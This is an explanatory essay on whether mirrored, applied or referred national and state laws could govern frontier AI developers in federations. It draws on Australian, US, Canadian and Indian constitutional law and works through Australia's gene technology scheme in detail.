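# Mirrored national and state legislation as a way to govern advanced AI in federations

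## What mirrored, applied and referred laws are

A federation is a country whose constitution divides law-making power between a national parliament and state or provincial parliaments. Australia, Canada, Germany, India and the United States are federations. New technologies fit this division badly because the people who wrote the constitution could not assign a subject that did not yet exist, and a single rule about a new technology may need both national and state powers. Federations have often responded by putting the rule into many statutes. The national parliament passes a law, and the states copy it, apply it or hand over the power to make it. A company that works across the country should then face the same duties everywhere.

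"Mirrored legislation" is a loose name for all of these arrangements. Governments have used them to regulate gene technology, radioactive materials and industrial chemicals, and the AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 raise the question of whether such arrangements would also suit advanced AI.

Those laws deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must publish a safety framework that sets out how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It must also report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. Some bills add an audit by an outside body. Current statutes usually cover models based on the computing power used to train them and developers based on their size, so only a handful of companies have the full duties. This weakens one of the usual reasons for involving states, that a national regulator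 cannot put an inspector in every town.

### Why one rule can need several statutes

Most of the examples here are Australian, because Australian drafters and scholars have documented how their schemes work in unusual detail. Section 51 of the Australian constitution lists most of the national parliament's powers, and what falls outside them stays with the states. In *Avoiding a 'Catch 22'* (2021), Guzyal Hill, a legal scholar who has spent years counting and sorting uniform laws, calls them a by-product of that design. Suppose a national parliament can regulate corporations but has no general power over universities, partnerships or state agencies. Its AI law would bind the large companies but not a university laboratory. A state could bind the laboratory, but only inside its own borders, so covering everybody would take both national and state laws.

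If the parliaments don't coordinate, firms pay to comply with different laws. The Parliament of Australia's *Basis and mechanisms for the harmonisation of legal systems*, part of a 2006 inquiry, reports that the telecoms company Optus put the cost of complying with several workplace safety and compensation regimes at five to ten per cent of its workers' compensation premiums. The Business Council of Australia cited an academic estimate of $20 billion a year for duplication and coordination across the federation. Both figures came from parties who wanted fewer regimes, and the inquiry's committee accepted that such costs can't always be measured precisely.

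The same committee heard several objections to uniformity. Compromise can pull every jurisdiction down to the weakest rule that all will accept, or up to the strictest one if the strictest government refuses to move. Uniform laws also stop states from experimenting. New Zealand's government, which took part because the inquiry also covered trans-Tasman law, argued that differences between legal systems are not a problem in themselves, and the committee agreed that each case needs to be weighed separately.

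Having several statutes also causes problems. Each parliament may assume that the other has covered an awkward case, or both may cover it in conflicting terms, and the statutes drift apart as governments change. Another complaint is about how these laws are made. Ministers from each government settle the scheme in private. *National Scheme Legislation* (Gastaldon, 2011), a brief for Queensland's members of parliament, explains that the ministers' agreement cannot legally oblige any state parliament to pass anything. In practice, though, a parliament may face a tight deadline, federal money that depends on passing the bill, and the argument that any amendment would break uniformity.

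### The three devices

Australia's standard definitions come from the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, which consists of the heads of the government drafting offices in Australia and New Zealand. Its *Protocol on Drafting National Uniform Legislation* (2018) sorts the main schemes by how the text becomes law in each jurisdiction.

Under an applied-law scheme, one parliament enacts the full text, known as the template law, and every other participating parliament passes a short Act that makes the text part of its own law. The host parliament can be a state's, where the subject belongs to the states (the committee's example is the registration of health practitioners), or the national one, where the subject is mostly national and the states fill in the rest. Drafters write the template in neutral terms such as "this jurisdiction" and "the court", and each local Act defines them. The committee's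 model clause applies the template "as in force from time to time", so when the host amends the template, the law changes in every applying state without a vote there. A state leaves by repealing its own short Act.

A mirror law, which the committee calls model legislation, is a full copy of an agreed text that each parliament enacts separately, with whatever local changes it needs to produce the same result. Each parliament can later amend or repeal its own copy. Australia's uniform Evidence Acts work this way. Gastaldon rates mirror laws as the device that limits a state's legislative independence least and is easiest to undermine, since parliaments' amendments can leave little uniformity.

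In a referral of powers, state parliaments pass Acts that give the national parliament authority over a matter, as section 51(xxxvii) of the Australian constitution allows, and the national parliament then legislates for everyone. A state can refer a subject, such as meat inspection, and let the national parliament write what it wants on it. Or it can refer only the power to enact a particular text, often with conditions on later amendment, which may include a request from every referring state. Referral Acts normally also provide for the referral to end, whether by a formal instrument from the state's governor, by a later state Act, or on a set date unless the state renews it. Gastaldon notes some uncertainty about the legal consequences when a state takes a referral back.

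### One rule under each device

An invented example helps show the differences. A federation has a national parliament and two states, East and West. The three governments agree that anyone who develops a frontier AI model must report a serious safety incident to a regulator within 72 hours. A year later, after a bad incident that came to light on the third day, they agree to cut the limit to 24 hours. Under its own powers, the national parliament can regulate only corporations, and West has a university laboratory that trains large models.

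| | Applied law | Mirror law | Referral of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enacts the 72-hour duty | The national parliament enacts the text; East and West pass short Acts applying it | All three parliaments enact the text in full | The national parliament, after East and West refer the power |
| Who cuts 72 hours to 24 | The national parliament | Each parliament, for its own Act | The national parliament, subject to any conditions in the referral |
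| When 24 hours binds the laboratory in West | On the day it binds everyone | When West passes its own amendment, if it does | On the day it binds everyone |
| How West leaves | It repeals its short Act | It repeals or rewrites its own Act | It ends the referral or lets it lapse |

Applied law and referral are a little more complicated in practice than the table shows. Some states put conditions on adopting the host's amendments automatically, and Western Australia generally refuses to do so. The committee's model Act therefore has an optional safeguard that lets a state parliament disallow an amendment made by the host. If East had this safeguard, the 24-hour limit would apply there from its first day until East's parliament disallowed it, and would continue to apply everywhere else.

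Mirror laws go wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose West puts the duty into an existing cybersecurity Act whose definition of "incident" covers only intrusions from outside. If a model escapes its developer's control without any intruder, the developer must report it in East but not in West, even though both parliaments voted for the "same" rule. Identically worded offences can also differ in what a prosecutor must prove. In the Australian jurisdictions that have adopted a common criminal code, including the national one, an offence with no stated mental element generally requires intention or recklessness by default. Elsewhere the same wording can have a different effect, so a prosecutor might have to prove in one place but not in the next that a developer meant to miss the deadline or was reckless about it.

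Peter Quiggin, then the national government's chief drafter, described these problems in a 2006 paper for Australia's attorneys-general that the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee reprints with its protocol. His worst example was the model law on the legal profession, which governments never finally settled, so each state enacted whatever version was current when its bill was introduced. When policy changes later, Quiggin wrote, governments can only accept different laws during the changeover or delay the change until the slowest parliament has acted. He reported that governments often find the delay unacceptable. For the reporting duty, either a developer would spend months owing East a report within 24 hours and West one within 72, or the limit that has already failed would stay in force everywhere for months. Quiggin thought the best way to get consistency was probably for one parliament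 to enact a text and the others to adopt it by reference, though he granted that some parliaments dislike this.

The committee offers those parliaments a compromise. A state enacts its own full copy of the law but lets its government amend that copy by regulation. The government can only use this power to carry out changes that the ministers of the participating jurisdictions have approved, and the state's parliament can strike down any such regulation. West could then move to 24 hours without a new Act, and its parliament could still reject the change.

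A state that never referred the power can instead "adopt" a national law that other states' referrals made possible. According to Gastaldon, the national government's view is that a state can adopt a law only as it stands at a particular time. On that view, if West adopted the Act in its first year, the 72-hour rule would apply there until West adopted the new version.

### How common the devices are, and what they cost

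Australians have argued for decades over how many types of scheme there are. Gastaldon traces the official lists, which had six types in a Western Australian committee's report of 1995, eight in a Senate working party's paper of 1996 and nine in Western Australia by 2002. One of the eight was "unilateralism", where each jurisdiction goes its own way, although the list was meant to cover methods for achieving uniformity. Hill (2019), in *Referred, Applied and Mirror Legislation as Primary Structures of National Uniform Legislation*, reviewed the existing classifications and the 84 sets of uniform Acts on the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee's list, and found that referred, applied and mirror structures predominated. Hill proposed using only those three, with variants sorted beneath them. The history of company law suggests that a subject can move from one device to another. Australia's colonies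 had their own companies Acts in the 1860s and 1870s. The states passed uniform ones in 1961 and 1962, an applied scheme followed in the 1990s, and since 2001 the subject has rested on a referral.

Hill (2020), in *Categories of the 'Art of the Impossible'*, sorted the same 84 sets by how they became uniform or failed to. In 31 sets, the laws converged by small steps, sometimes over decades. Another 16 were uniform from the outset because a political opening happened to bring governments into agreement. In 14, governments needed uniformity but could not easily agree on it, so they settled for workarounds such as skeletal Acts that leave the substance for later. In the remaining 23, jurisdictions firmly preferred to stay different. Fewer than one set in five started out uniform, which is a discouraging rate for anyone hoping to pass matching AI laws quickly in several parliaments.

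In *Modelling sustainable uniformity of the Australian national uniform legislation through ordinal regression*, Hill, Sebastian and Bar-Siman-Tov (2023) modelled lasting uniformity with ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ranked grades. They say uniform laws are difficult to draft because many governments, with different knowledge and competing priorities, must cooperate.

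How much authority state parliaments lose to uniformity is harder to measure. An official told a Western Australian parliamentary hearing in 2010 that "either there is uniformity or there is State sovereignty". Hill's 2021 study tested that claim against 173 reports by Western Australian parliamentary committees on uniform bills, and found that encroachment on the parliament's authority was rare and came from specific practices. Bills that encroached more blatantly would probably have been dropped before reaching a committee, as Hill concedes, so the rate among all proposals is likely higher. One of those practices is applying a law that another parliament can amend "from time to time", which is also how the 24-hour limit takes effect in West on the first day.

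### Four tests

Any version of the reporting duty can be tested for enforcement gaps, preemption disputes and regulator independence. An enforcement gap exists if some developer, place or kind of incident falls outside every regulator's reach, as West's university laboratory would under a national Act alone. A preemption dispute arises if a developer can argue that national law has displaced, or preempted, the state duty, and can delay its report while a court decides. The regulators who receive the reports are independent if no minister, single government or handful of companies they oversee can withhold their funding or steer their work.

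The last test is how long an amendment takes to bind everyone after governments agree on it. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so a scheme that takes two years to cut a deadline from 72 hours to 24 will be regulating outdated models. Changing the deadline overnight, however, bypasses the state parliaments, which might have noticed a mistake in the new text.

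## Checking how far national power reaches

Anyone designing mirrored AI laws should first find out whether the national parliament could regulate frontier developers alone. If one Act can bind them all, a mirrored scheme may bring little gain for the extra effort. In the United States, Congress almost certainly has the power. Australia's national parliament could reach nearly every body likely to build a frontier model. India's probably could too, and the constitution lets states ask it to legislate on subjects outside its power. The Canadian parliament's power is less clear, and Canada's long attempt to create a national securities regulator shows the risk of relying on many parliaments to pass the same text.

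### Australia

Section 51(xx) of the Australian constitution, known as the corporations power, lets the national parliament make laws about foreign corporations and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. The leading decision on its reach is the High Court's *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006), usually called the Work Choices case. Five states and two unions sued after the national government rebuilt its workplace law on this power. The court upheld the law five to two.

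The Australian Government Solicitor, which had represented the winning national government, explained the ruling in *Litigation notes No. 14* (2006). Parliament may impose obligations on a corporation and regulate its activities, relationships and business. It may also regulate the corporation's employees and shareholders, and anyone whose conduct can affect its business. The majority found no basis in the text for the states' arguments that the power covered only a corporation's dealings with outsiders, and that a law had to relate to the corporation being a trading, financial or foreign one. On that reading, parliament could order any trading corporation to report an AI incident within 72 hours without a separate power over AI. It could probably also bind an auditing partnership inspecting such a company.

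The majority also let the national parliament exclude state laws from a field without making its own detailed rules on everything in it. Both dissenting judges thought this went too far. Justice Kirby warned that national law could take over areas that states had run for a century, including universities and hospitals, as the bodies in those areas incorporated. Justice Callinan feared that each state parliament would become "an impotent debating society".

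The judges did not decide what counts as a trading corporation. Also, no one asked them to reconsider a 1990 ruling that the power does not generally extend to creating companies. That ruling is one reason Australian company law depends on the states having referred power to the national parliament.

Workplace law gives an idea of who falls outside national power. The government had estimated that its national powers together would cover up to 85 per cent of employees. *State referred national system businesses*, published by the Fair Work Ombudsman, the national workplace regulator, lists those outside constitutional coverage as sole traders, partnerships, some state government employees, and corporations whose main activity is neither trading nor financial. Five states filled most of this gap by referring power to the national parliament. Western Australia did not, so its partnerships,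 sole traders and non-trading corporations are still under state law, according to the Ombudsman's *Fair Work system*. The exception is most partnerships that have a company as a partner.

Even within the five referring states, the rules differ between businesses. A new national definition of employment took effect in August 2024 but does not apply to the referred businesses for most purposes, so a partnership and a company in the same state can face different tests of whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. The Ombudsman does not tell businesses which group they are in and advises those who are unsure to get legal help. A frontier AI law with the same gap would require classifying far fewer parties.

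Australia's national laws may reach the university laboratory in the earlier example more easily than it seemed. In 2015 the High Court of Australia held unanimously that Queensland Rail, a labour-hire body that supplied workers to run the state's railways, was a trading corporation under national workplace law. A university that sells courses and research on a large scale might also qualify, though a court would have to look at what it does. State departments are harder to reach, because the constitution bars national laws that single out states for a burden that limits their capacity to govern.

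Parliament also has power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic and other like services" under section 51(v). The Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government, considered this power when it was designing a privacy law. Its *Constitutional issues* (2014) notes that courts had applied the power to radio and television and that the internet would probably count as well, though the High Court had not yet considered this. Lawyers writing for Global Legal Post around 2024 thought that the power might support an AI law. The power would suit rules for a chatbot that people use online, including one run by a sole trader, whom the corporations power does not cover. It would be less suited to rules about laboratory tests of a model that nobody outside can use yet.

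Drafters can also combine powers. The ALRC's *Commonwealth legislative powers* does this for a proposed law on classifying films, games and online material. It uses the trade power for imports and interstate sales, the communications power for online distribution, the corporations power for sales by companies, and the defence, territories and external affairs powers for particular cases. The external affairs power could matter for AI because most frontier models come from overseas. The Australian Government Solicitor also describes a 2006 case on child sex tourism in which a majority of the High Court accepted that this power covers conduct outside Australia.

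### The United States

Congress regulates business mainly under the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over commerce with foreign nations and among the states. This power doesn't depend on an organization's legal form, so Congress could bind a partnership or a private university on the same terms as a company. The power has limits, and the Supreme Court struck down a federal gun law for school zones in 1995 because it went beyond them, according to *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide by the advocacy group Better Balance. But developers sell access to frontier models nationwide, and an article in the online law journal Just Security accepts that Congress clearly can regulate AI, while opposing a federal ban on state AI laws.

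Congress has much less freedom in dealing with state governments. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the constitution does not give to the national government, and the Supreme Court has read it to bar Congress from "commandeering" states. Riggs's *Moratoria After Murphy* traces this rule through three cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the court struck down a provision that required states to regulate radioactive waste to federal standards or else take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that state and local police help with background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a law that stopped states from authorising sports betting but did not ban the betting itself.

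Under this rule, Congress can't order fifty legislatures to copy its AI statute or order a state's attorney general to enforce a federal reporting duty. The rule applies differently to state universities, because they would be developing AI rather than regulating it. Riggs cites a 2023 decision in which the court said that laws applying evenly to state and private bodies do not typically raise a Tenth Amendment problem.

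Congress can still let states choose between enforcing federal standards themselves and leaving that to the federal government. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), on a 1977 Act that set national environmental standards for surface coal mining. A state that wanted to regulate its own mines permanently had to submit a programme to the Secretary of the Interior, showing that its legislature had enacted the federal standards and that it had the staff and expertise to enforce them. If it didn't submit a satisfactory programme, the Secretary would run a federal one there. Under the U.S. Code, a federal programme displaces any state mining law that interferes with it.

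Coal companies and Virginia argued that the threat of a federal takeover forced states to take part. The trial judge agreed, calling the choice "no choice at all" because a state's programme had to meet federal standards anyway. Justice Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that no state had to enforce the standards or spend any money on them. If a state declined, the federal government would carry the whole burden. He added that Congress could have banned all state regulation of surface mining, and saw no reason why giving the states a role instead should make the Act suspect.

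Eleven years later, the Supreme Court struck down the radioactive waste provision because both of its options required a state to act, and neither let the state leave the problem to the federal government. A frontier AI Act on the *Hodel* model would impose the 72-hour duty directly on developers. States with a matching law and a capable office could enforce it, and a federal agency would enforce it everywhere else.

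Most mining states accepted the offer, but their programmes were slow to take effect. By March 1980, more than two and a half years after the Act passed, every state with surface mining or the prospect of it had applied, except Alaska, Georgia and Washington. In the first decisions, the Secretary approved three programmes outright, eight on condition of changes and ten only in part, and rejected three because the state legislatures had not enacted the necessary laws. In the meantime, federal inspectors enforced interim standards. An AI law would need a similar interim arrangement, because developers would release many new models in two and a half years.

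Lawyers disagree over whether Congress could remove state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The article in Just Security argues that this was probably unconstitutional because it would have regulated only the states. Riggs argues that it was lawful, though he thinks broad preemption without federal standards is a bad idea. *Murphy* requires a preemptive law to impose restrictions or confer rights on private parties, and Riggs thinks a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law is enough. His best example is the federal law that stops states from regulating airline fares, which is phrased as an order to states but which the Supreme Court treats as giving airlines a right. He also notes that the Court has never struck down an explicit preemption clause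 because the federal rules behind it were too limited.

The airline example is a better response to the complaint about wording than to the complaint about the lack of rules, because airlines remain under federal constraints. The Supreme Court could accept Riggs's theory, but a developer that relied on it would be taking a risk. Congress could avoid the dispute by pairing preemption with federal duties. Hung (2026), writing about the same provision, prefers a cooperative model that leaves states room to experiment, which is closer to the arrangement in *Hodel*.

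### Canada's securities regulator

In Canada the provinces regulate securities, meaning shares, bonds and similar investments. *Finish the Job* (Bourque and Hyndman, 2026) describes how the federal government tried to change this. Hyndman headed the federal office set up to create a new regulator, so he is not a neutral observer, but the account is frank about why the project failed.

The federal government set up the office in 2009 and drafted a national Securities Act that provinces could opt into. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the draft. The court said the federal power over general trade and commerce did not cover the day-to-day regulation of securities markets, although it did cover national data collection and systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads to the rest. The court also suggested that governments could work together to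 build a national regulator.

Federal ministers took up the suggestion. Over several years, Ontario, British Columbia, six smaller provinces and territories, and the federal government agreed on a scheme in which each participating province or territory would enact the same model Act on everyday regulation. The federal Parliament would pass a separate Act on systemic risk and financial crime. A single regulator would administer both Acts under a council of ministers. Amendments to the model Act would need the support of at least half the council, including the ministers from Ontario and British Columbia.

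Québec, which did not take part, challenged the scheme in court. A majority of its Court of Appeal found that the council's role in amendments limited what provincial legislatures could enact. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018) reversed that ruling because the council could only propose changes, and each legislature remained free to reject them or the model Act itself. Even if the governments had agreed to bind their legislatures, the promise would have had no legal effect, because ministers cannot limit a legislature's power to make law. The court also noted that neither level of government may transfer primary law-making power over its exclusive subjects to the other's legislature, which rules out an Australian-style referral of those subjects in Canada.

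The scheme never started. Governments planned to launch the regulator in mid-2015, but writing common legislation proved far harder than they had expected. They moved the date back several times and by 2019 were calling it "under review". The favourable ruling in 2018 did not revive the work. The body preparing the launch paused its operations on 31 March 2021. In a statement quoted in Insurance Portal's *Organization behind national regulator project quietly shutters operations*, it blamed delays while governments dealt with the pandemic and reformed their own securities laws. That June, Parliament voted down further money for the federal office. Bourque and Hyndman now see no advantage in trying again for a single regulator in the foreseeable future.

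The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, since the project was already more than four years behind schedule when the pandemic began. Québec, Alberta and Manitoba never joined, and Investment Executive's *Shuttering of national securities regulator came as no surprise to industry* quotes a Toronto securities lawyer who thought the scheme "too cumbersome" to be much of an improvement. The provinces also had a working alternative, a "passport" system under which a company deals with one provincial regulator for most approvals. Every province and territory except Ontario has joined it, as Québec's finance minister pointed out in the Government of Quebec's *Minister of Finance's reaction to the suspension of activities*, which welcomed the pause.

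The court upheld the scheme because every legislature could refuse it, and the scheme then stalled while the governments worked on the provincial legislation. A mirrored AI law could likewise be valid and still leave governments without a regulator for a decade. A sensible precaution is to put the most urgent duties in a law that does not depend on the others. Canada's federal office eventually planned for the systemic-risk Act to pass without waiting for the provinces, but the office lost its funding first.

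The 2011 ruling may also be a guide for AI. A federal law aimed at catastrophic failures of a few very capable models is closer to regulating systemic risk than to regulating the market day to day, so the trade power might support it. Rules on how hospitals or employers use AI would more likely fall to the provinces. No court has tested this comparison, and a province could bring a challenge, as Québec did.

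### India's Article 252

India's constitution gives the national Parliament power over telephones, broadcasting and similar forms of communication, and over any subject not assigned to the states. A new subject such as frontier AI would therefore probably fall under Parliament's power. The states keep police, public order and public health, so a national law that told state police how to respond to an AI incident could raise difficulties.

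Under Article 252 of India's constitution, Parliament may pass an Act on a state subject if the legislatures of two or more states pass resolutions asking it to. The Act applies in those states, and any other state can join later by passing its own resolution. This works much like a referral of powers in Australia, but it is harder for a state to leave, because only Parliament can amend or repeal the Act, and only through the same procedure of state resolutions.

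Suppose Parliament had set the invented reporting duty's 72-hour limit at the request of East and West, and then wanted to cut it to 24 hours. The new limit would apply only in the states that asked for it or adopted it. If East agreed and West did not, West would keep the old limit, and its own legislature couldn't shorten it. Something similar has happened with India's main water pollution Act, which Parliament passed in 1974 at the request of twelve states. When Parliament replaced several of the Act's criminal penalties with financial ones in 2024, the change applied at first only in Himachal Pradesh, Rajasthan and the territories that the national government administers.

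### When matching state laws still help

Even a national parliament with broad power may want matching state laws to cover the people it can't reach. In Australia, these would be some partnerships, sole traders and state bodies. Few of them are likely to train a frontier model, but some may modify or run one, and a short state Act could give them the same duties as a company. Whether such an Act is worthwhile depends on how far the law's duties extend beyond the original developers.

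Staffing is another reason to mirror legislation. National regulators may want help from state investigators and prosecutors, but in the United States, Congress can't order them to provide it. State officers will take part only if their state agrees, and a state law can give them a clear duty and a budget. The mining Act encouraged states to help with interim enforcement by offering to reimburse their costs. Because there are only a few frontier developers to supervise, state help matters less for routine inspections than for emergencies, when local officers may arrive first. National officers may not be able to help states in the same way, because some constitutions limit how far they can enforce state law.

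A national parliament may also have the power to legislate and not use it. In the United States, this is the strongest reason for states to act. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws and declined both times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House again asked Congress to override "burdensome" state laws in March 2026. Meanwhile, states have been free to legislate, within the limits courts place on state laws that burden interstate trade.

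Australia's parliament has not passed a general AI law either. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that parliament appointed a joint committee in August 2026 to examine AI's risks and opportunities, while the government planned a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety from the start. A state that wanted a 72-hour reporting duty sooner could pass its own, though a later national Act might displace it.

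## Building an applied-law scheme for gene technology

Universities and state agencies do a good deal of Australia's work with gene technology, and the national parliament's power over them is less certain than its power over other bodies. So when Australian governments set out to regulate the field in the late 1990s, a national Act alone would have left gaps. They created a scheme in which one regulator administers laws passed by nine parliaments, and it has operated since 21 June 2001.

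Gene technology means any technique for modifying genes or other genetic material, apart from sexual reproduction and some methods the law excludes. A genetically modified organism, or GMO, is a living thing changed in this way, such as a cotton plant, a laboratory bacterium or a live vaccine. Before 2001, research institutions voluntarily followed guidelines from national committees.

### The agreement, the Acts and the regulator

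The heads of all nine governments signed the Gene Technology Agreement in 2001 and reaffirmed it in 2008. Under the agreement, each state and territory must pass and maintain a law that corresponds to the national one, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Legislation*, an official summary. Because the agreement cannot bind the parliaments, the national Act adds consequences for a state whose law no longer corresponds to it.

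The Australian Department of Health's *The Third Review of the National Gene Technology Scheme* (2018) describes how the agreement set up a meeting of ministers, one from each government, now called the Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting. In 2018 some members were health ministers and others held agriculture or environment portfolios. The ministers can issue policy principles, which the regulator may not contradict when granting a licence, and guidelines, which the regulator must take into account. They approve most regulations, and a committee of senior officials prepares their decisions. The agreement also requires them to approve any draft amending Bill before it enters the national parliament, as the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Consultation on the draft Gene Technology Amendment Bill 2024* explains. State ministers therefore see a change before it becomes law anywhere, which partly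 makes up for some state parliaments never voting on it.

The main statute is the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Act 2000*. It forbids anyone to deal with a genetically modified organism without authorisation, and "dealing" includes experimenting with, breeding, growing, importing, transporting and disposing of one. The Act's purpose is to protect people's health and safety and the environment by identifying and managing the risks of gene technology. It creates the Gene Technology Regulator, a single office holder who decides every licence application without direction from ministers. Two committees advise the regulator, one made up of scientists and the other dealing with ethical and community concerns. Each state and territory has its own Act for people the national Act does not cover, and the same regulator administers those Acts too.

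### How the Acts join

Sections 12 to 20 of the national Act connect it to the state laws, and most of the connections depend on a declaration. A state law becomes a "corresponding State law" when the national minister declares, by notice in the government gazette, that it corresponds to the national Act. The declaration also covers later amendments to the state law. The national minister may revoke it only if the state asks, if the state amends its law in a way that a majority of the ministers' meeting has not agreed to, or if the state fails to make an agreed amendment within a reasonable period, which the Act does not define. The majority must include the national government, which can therefore veto changes, but the minister cannot revoke a declaration merely because the national government dislikes a state's policy.

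Once the declaration is in place, section 17 lets the state law give functions and powers to the regulator, other national officers and the two advisory committees, and authorises them to accept. Without this provision, a state could copy the national Act exactly and still have nobody to administer it. The regulator can enter approvals under state law in the same public register as national ones, with a note where necessary to tell them apart. Under section 20, a licence is no less valid because it was issued for the purposes of both laws, so an applicant can receive one licence from one office.

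Under section 16, the national Act is not intended to preempt any state law that can operate alongside it. The national government can make exceptions by regulation, but only for state laws that single out GMOs, and only in states that have no corresponding law. A state that joins the scheme therefore protects its other GMO laws from this kind of override. An organisation prosecuted under a state's matching Act would also struggle to argue that the national Act had displaced it, since the national parliament has stated the opposite intention. Section 16 does not save a state law that directly contradicts the national Act.

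Overlapping laws create a risk of double punishment. A company in New South Wales that grows an unlicensed crop may break both the state and national Acts. If a court has punished it under the state Act, section 18 of the national Act bars punishment for the same offence under national law. The state Act has the reverse rule. Under section 19, if a state law allows appeals to the national administrative tribunal against the regulator's decisions, the tribunal can hear appeals against those decisions that the national regulations list.

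Under the remaining provision, section 14, a state with a corresponding law can send the national minister a "wind-back notice", and the national Act then stops applying to that state's universities and agencies. Queensland was using this arrangement in 2013, according to *Review of the Gene Technology Act 2001 (Queensland)* (Taylor, Mitchell and Sward, 2013), a report that the state commissioned. The report describes the arrangement as a way for Queensland to keep some regulatory influence over its own institutions.

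The wind-back is also a safeguard, because it lasts only while a corresponding law is in force. If the minister revoked the declaration, the regulator would lose its state powers, but the national Act would again apply to the state's universities and agencies as far as the constitution allows. Most people working with gene technology would probably still be regulated, although a few working within one state might not be.

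### Applying the text or copying it

The *Gene Technology (New South Wales) Act 2003* is only nine printed pages long. It applies the national gene technology laws, "as in force for the time being", as law of the state, so national amendments take effect there automatically. One sentence of the Act also removes the national text's constitutional limits by applying it as if it extended to everything on which the state can legislate, including the activities of universities, state laboratories and sole traders.

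Much of the rest of the scheme covers details that a drafter could easily miss. To keep the required proof the same under both laws, New South Wales treats an offence against the applied text as a national offence, from investigation and bail to sentencing and appeal, and declares that it is not a state offence. The national rules for interpreting statutes replace the state's own, and the national laws on privacy, freedom of information and complaints to the ombudsman also apply. Fees and fines go to the national government. The state does not try to give the federal courts jurisdiction, because the High Court held in 1999 that states have no power to do so.

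Tasmania copied most of this in its *Gene Technology (Tasmania) Act 2012*, which replaced a full state Act of 2001, but it kept some control. Its government can make a regulation that applies the national law in Tasmania as if a particular amendment had never taken effect. A licence has no force there if the licensed activity breaches a state order on GMOs. The minister must also put each national amendment before the state parliament within ten sitting days after it takes effect, although this doesn't affect whether the amendment operates.

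Queensland and the Northern Territory also adopt national changes automatically. Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have instead written the rules into their own Acts and regulations, and must amend both when the national text changes. The Australian Department of Health's 2018 report places Western Australia in neither group. In a state that copies the rules, the same regulator may have to apply different requirements to two organisations doing similar work until the state's parliament updates its law.

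### Who comes under which law

Under section 13, the national Act covers trading, financial and foreign corporations, overseas and interstate trade, and national government bodies. It also covers anything a person does that may spread diseases or pests. This part presumably relies on the national power over quarantine, and it could bring in a sole trader or a state department whose work might let an organism escape.

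A wind-back notice removes the disease and pest basis for applying the national Act in that state, and takes universities and state agencies out of the Act's reach. Anyone working under a licence that one of those bodies holds under state law is also outside the national Act, so a contractor on a university's field trial does not need to work out separately which Act applies. The table covers work that stays within one state.

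| Who is working with the GMO | National Act before a wind-back notice | National Act after a wind-back notice | Is the state Act needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading company | Applies | Applies | No |
| National government body | Applies | Applies | No |
| Sole trader | Applies if the work may spread a disease or pest | Does not apply | Yes |
| State agency | Applies if it is a trading corporation, or if the work may spread a disease or pest | Does not apply | Yes |
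| University | Applies if it is a trading corporation, or if the work may spread a disease or pest | Does not apply | Yes |

Gene technology law mostly does not depend on whether a given university is a trading corporation. After a wind-back notice, the national Act does not apply to the university either way. Before the notice, the university may come under both national and state law, but the rules on double punishment and dual-purpose licences make the overlap fairly harmless. The exception is the Australian National University, which stays under national law even after a wind-back notice because it falls outside the Act's definition of a higher education institution.

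The national Act binds every government in the country but does not allow any of them to be prosecuted for an offence, and more state laws would not close this gap. If a state agriculture department planted a genetically modified crop without a licence, the regulator could issue directions or seek an injunction, but could not have the department fined. An AI law written the same way would give a government laboratory the same duties as a private developer but weaker reasons to comply.

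### One vaccine trial through the licensing system

The University of Tasmania holds a licence (DIR-195) to test a genetically modified vaccine against the contagious facial cancer that affects Tasmanian devils. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Quarterly activities report for January* (2025) includes the trial. Because the university is a state institution in a state that applies the national text, its case shows how the parts of the scheme work together.

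The law sets stricter controls for riskier work. The regulations, as published by the Australian Government (2019), exempt contained research with well-understood organisms from licensing. They also list low-risk work that an organisation may do without a licence but must notify. The regulator can place a dealing on the GMO Register if it poses minimal risk, and anyone may then do it, subject to any conditions. Riskier work needs a licence. The main kinds of licence cover work in containment and intentional release into the environment, and a third covers people who inadvertently come into possession of a GMO. In an emergency, such as a disease outbreak, the national minister can temporarily authorise a dealing without a licence.

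The devil trial is in the release class. An organism counts as released if someone intentionally puts it into the open environment, even with measures to stop it spreading, so a small, carefully controlled trial is still a release. The Act has a separate track for such limited releases.

The university applies to the regulator, who can ask for more information and then prepares a risk assessment and a risk management plan. The 2018 report explains that for a release, the regulator must publish the assessment and plan and give the public at least 30 days to comment. The regulator also consults the states, the scientific committee and the national bodies responsible for food, medicines, pesticides, industrial chemicals and quarantine. The regulator can issue the licence only if it is consistent with the ministers' policy principles and the regulator is satisfied that the risks can be managed.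 The regulator must also consider whether the applicant is suitable to hold a licence.

The vaccine might help to save a threatened species, but the regulator considers only its risks and how to control them. Some people who made submissions to the 2018 review thought this too cautious. The reviewers kept the rule because they thought a focus on risk best served the scheme's object.

If the regulator refuses a licence, the university can ask for an internal review and then go to the national tribunal. Members of the public who commented on the plan have no such right. A licence comes with conditions, which may cover monitoring, audits and what the holder must tell the people working under it. Early in 2025 the regulator's staff met the university to check whether its licence conditions were practical and whether it was following them.

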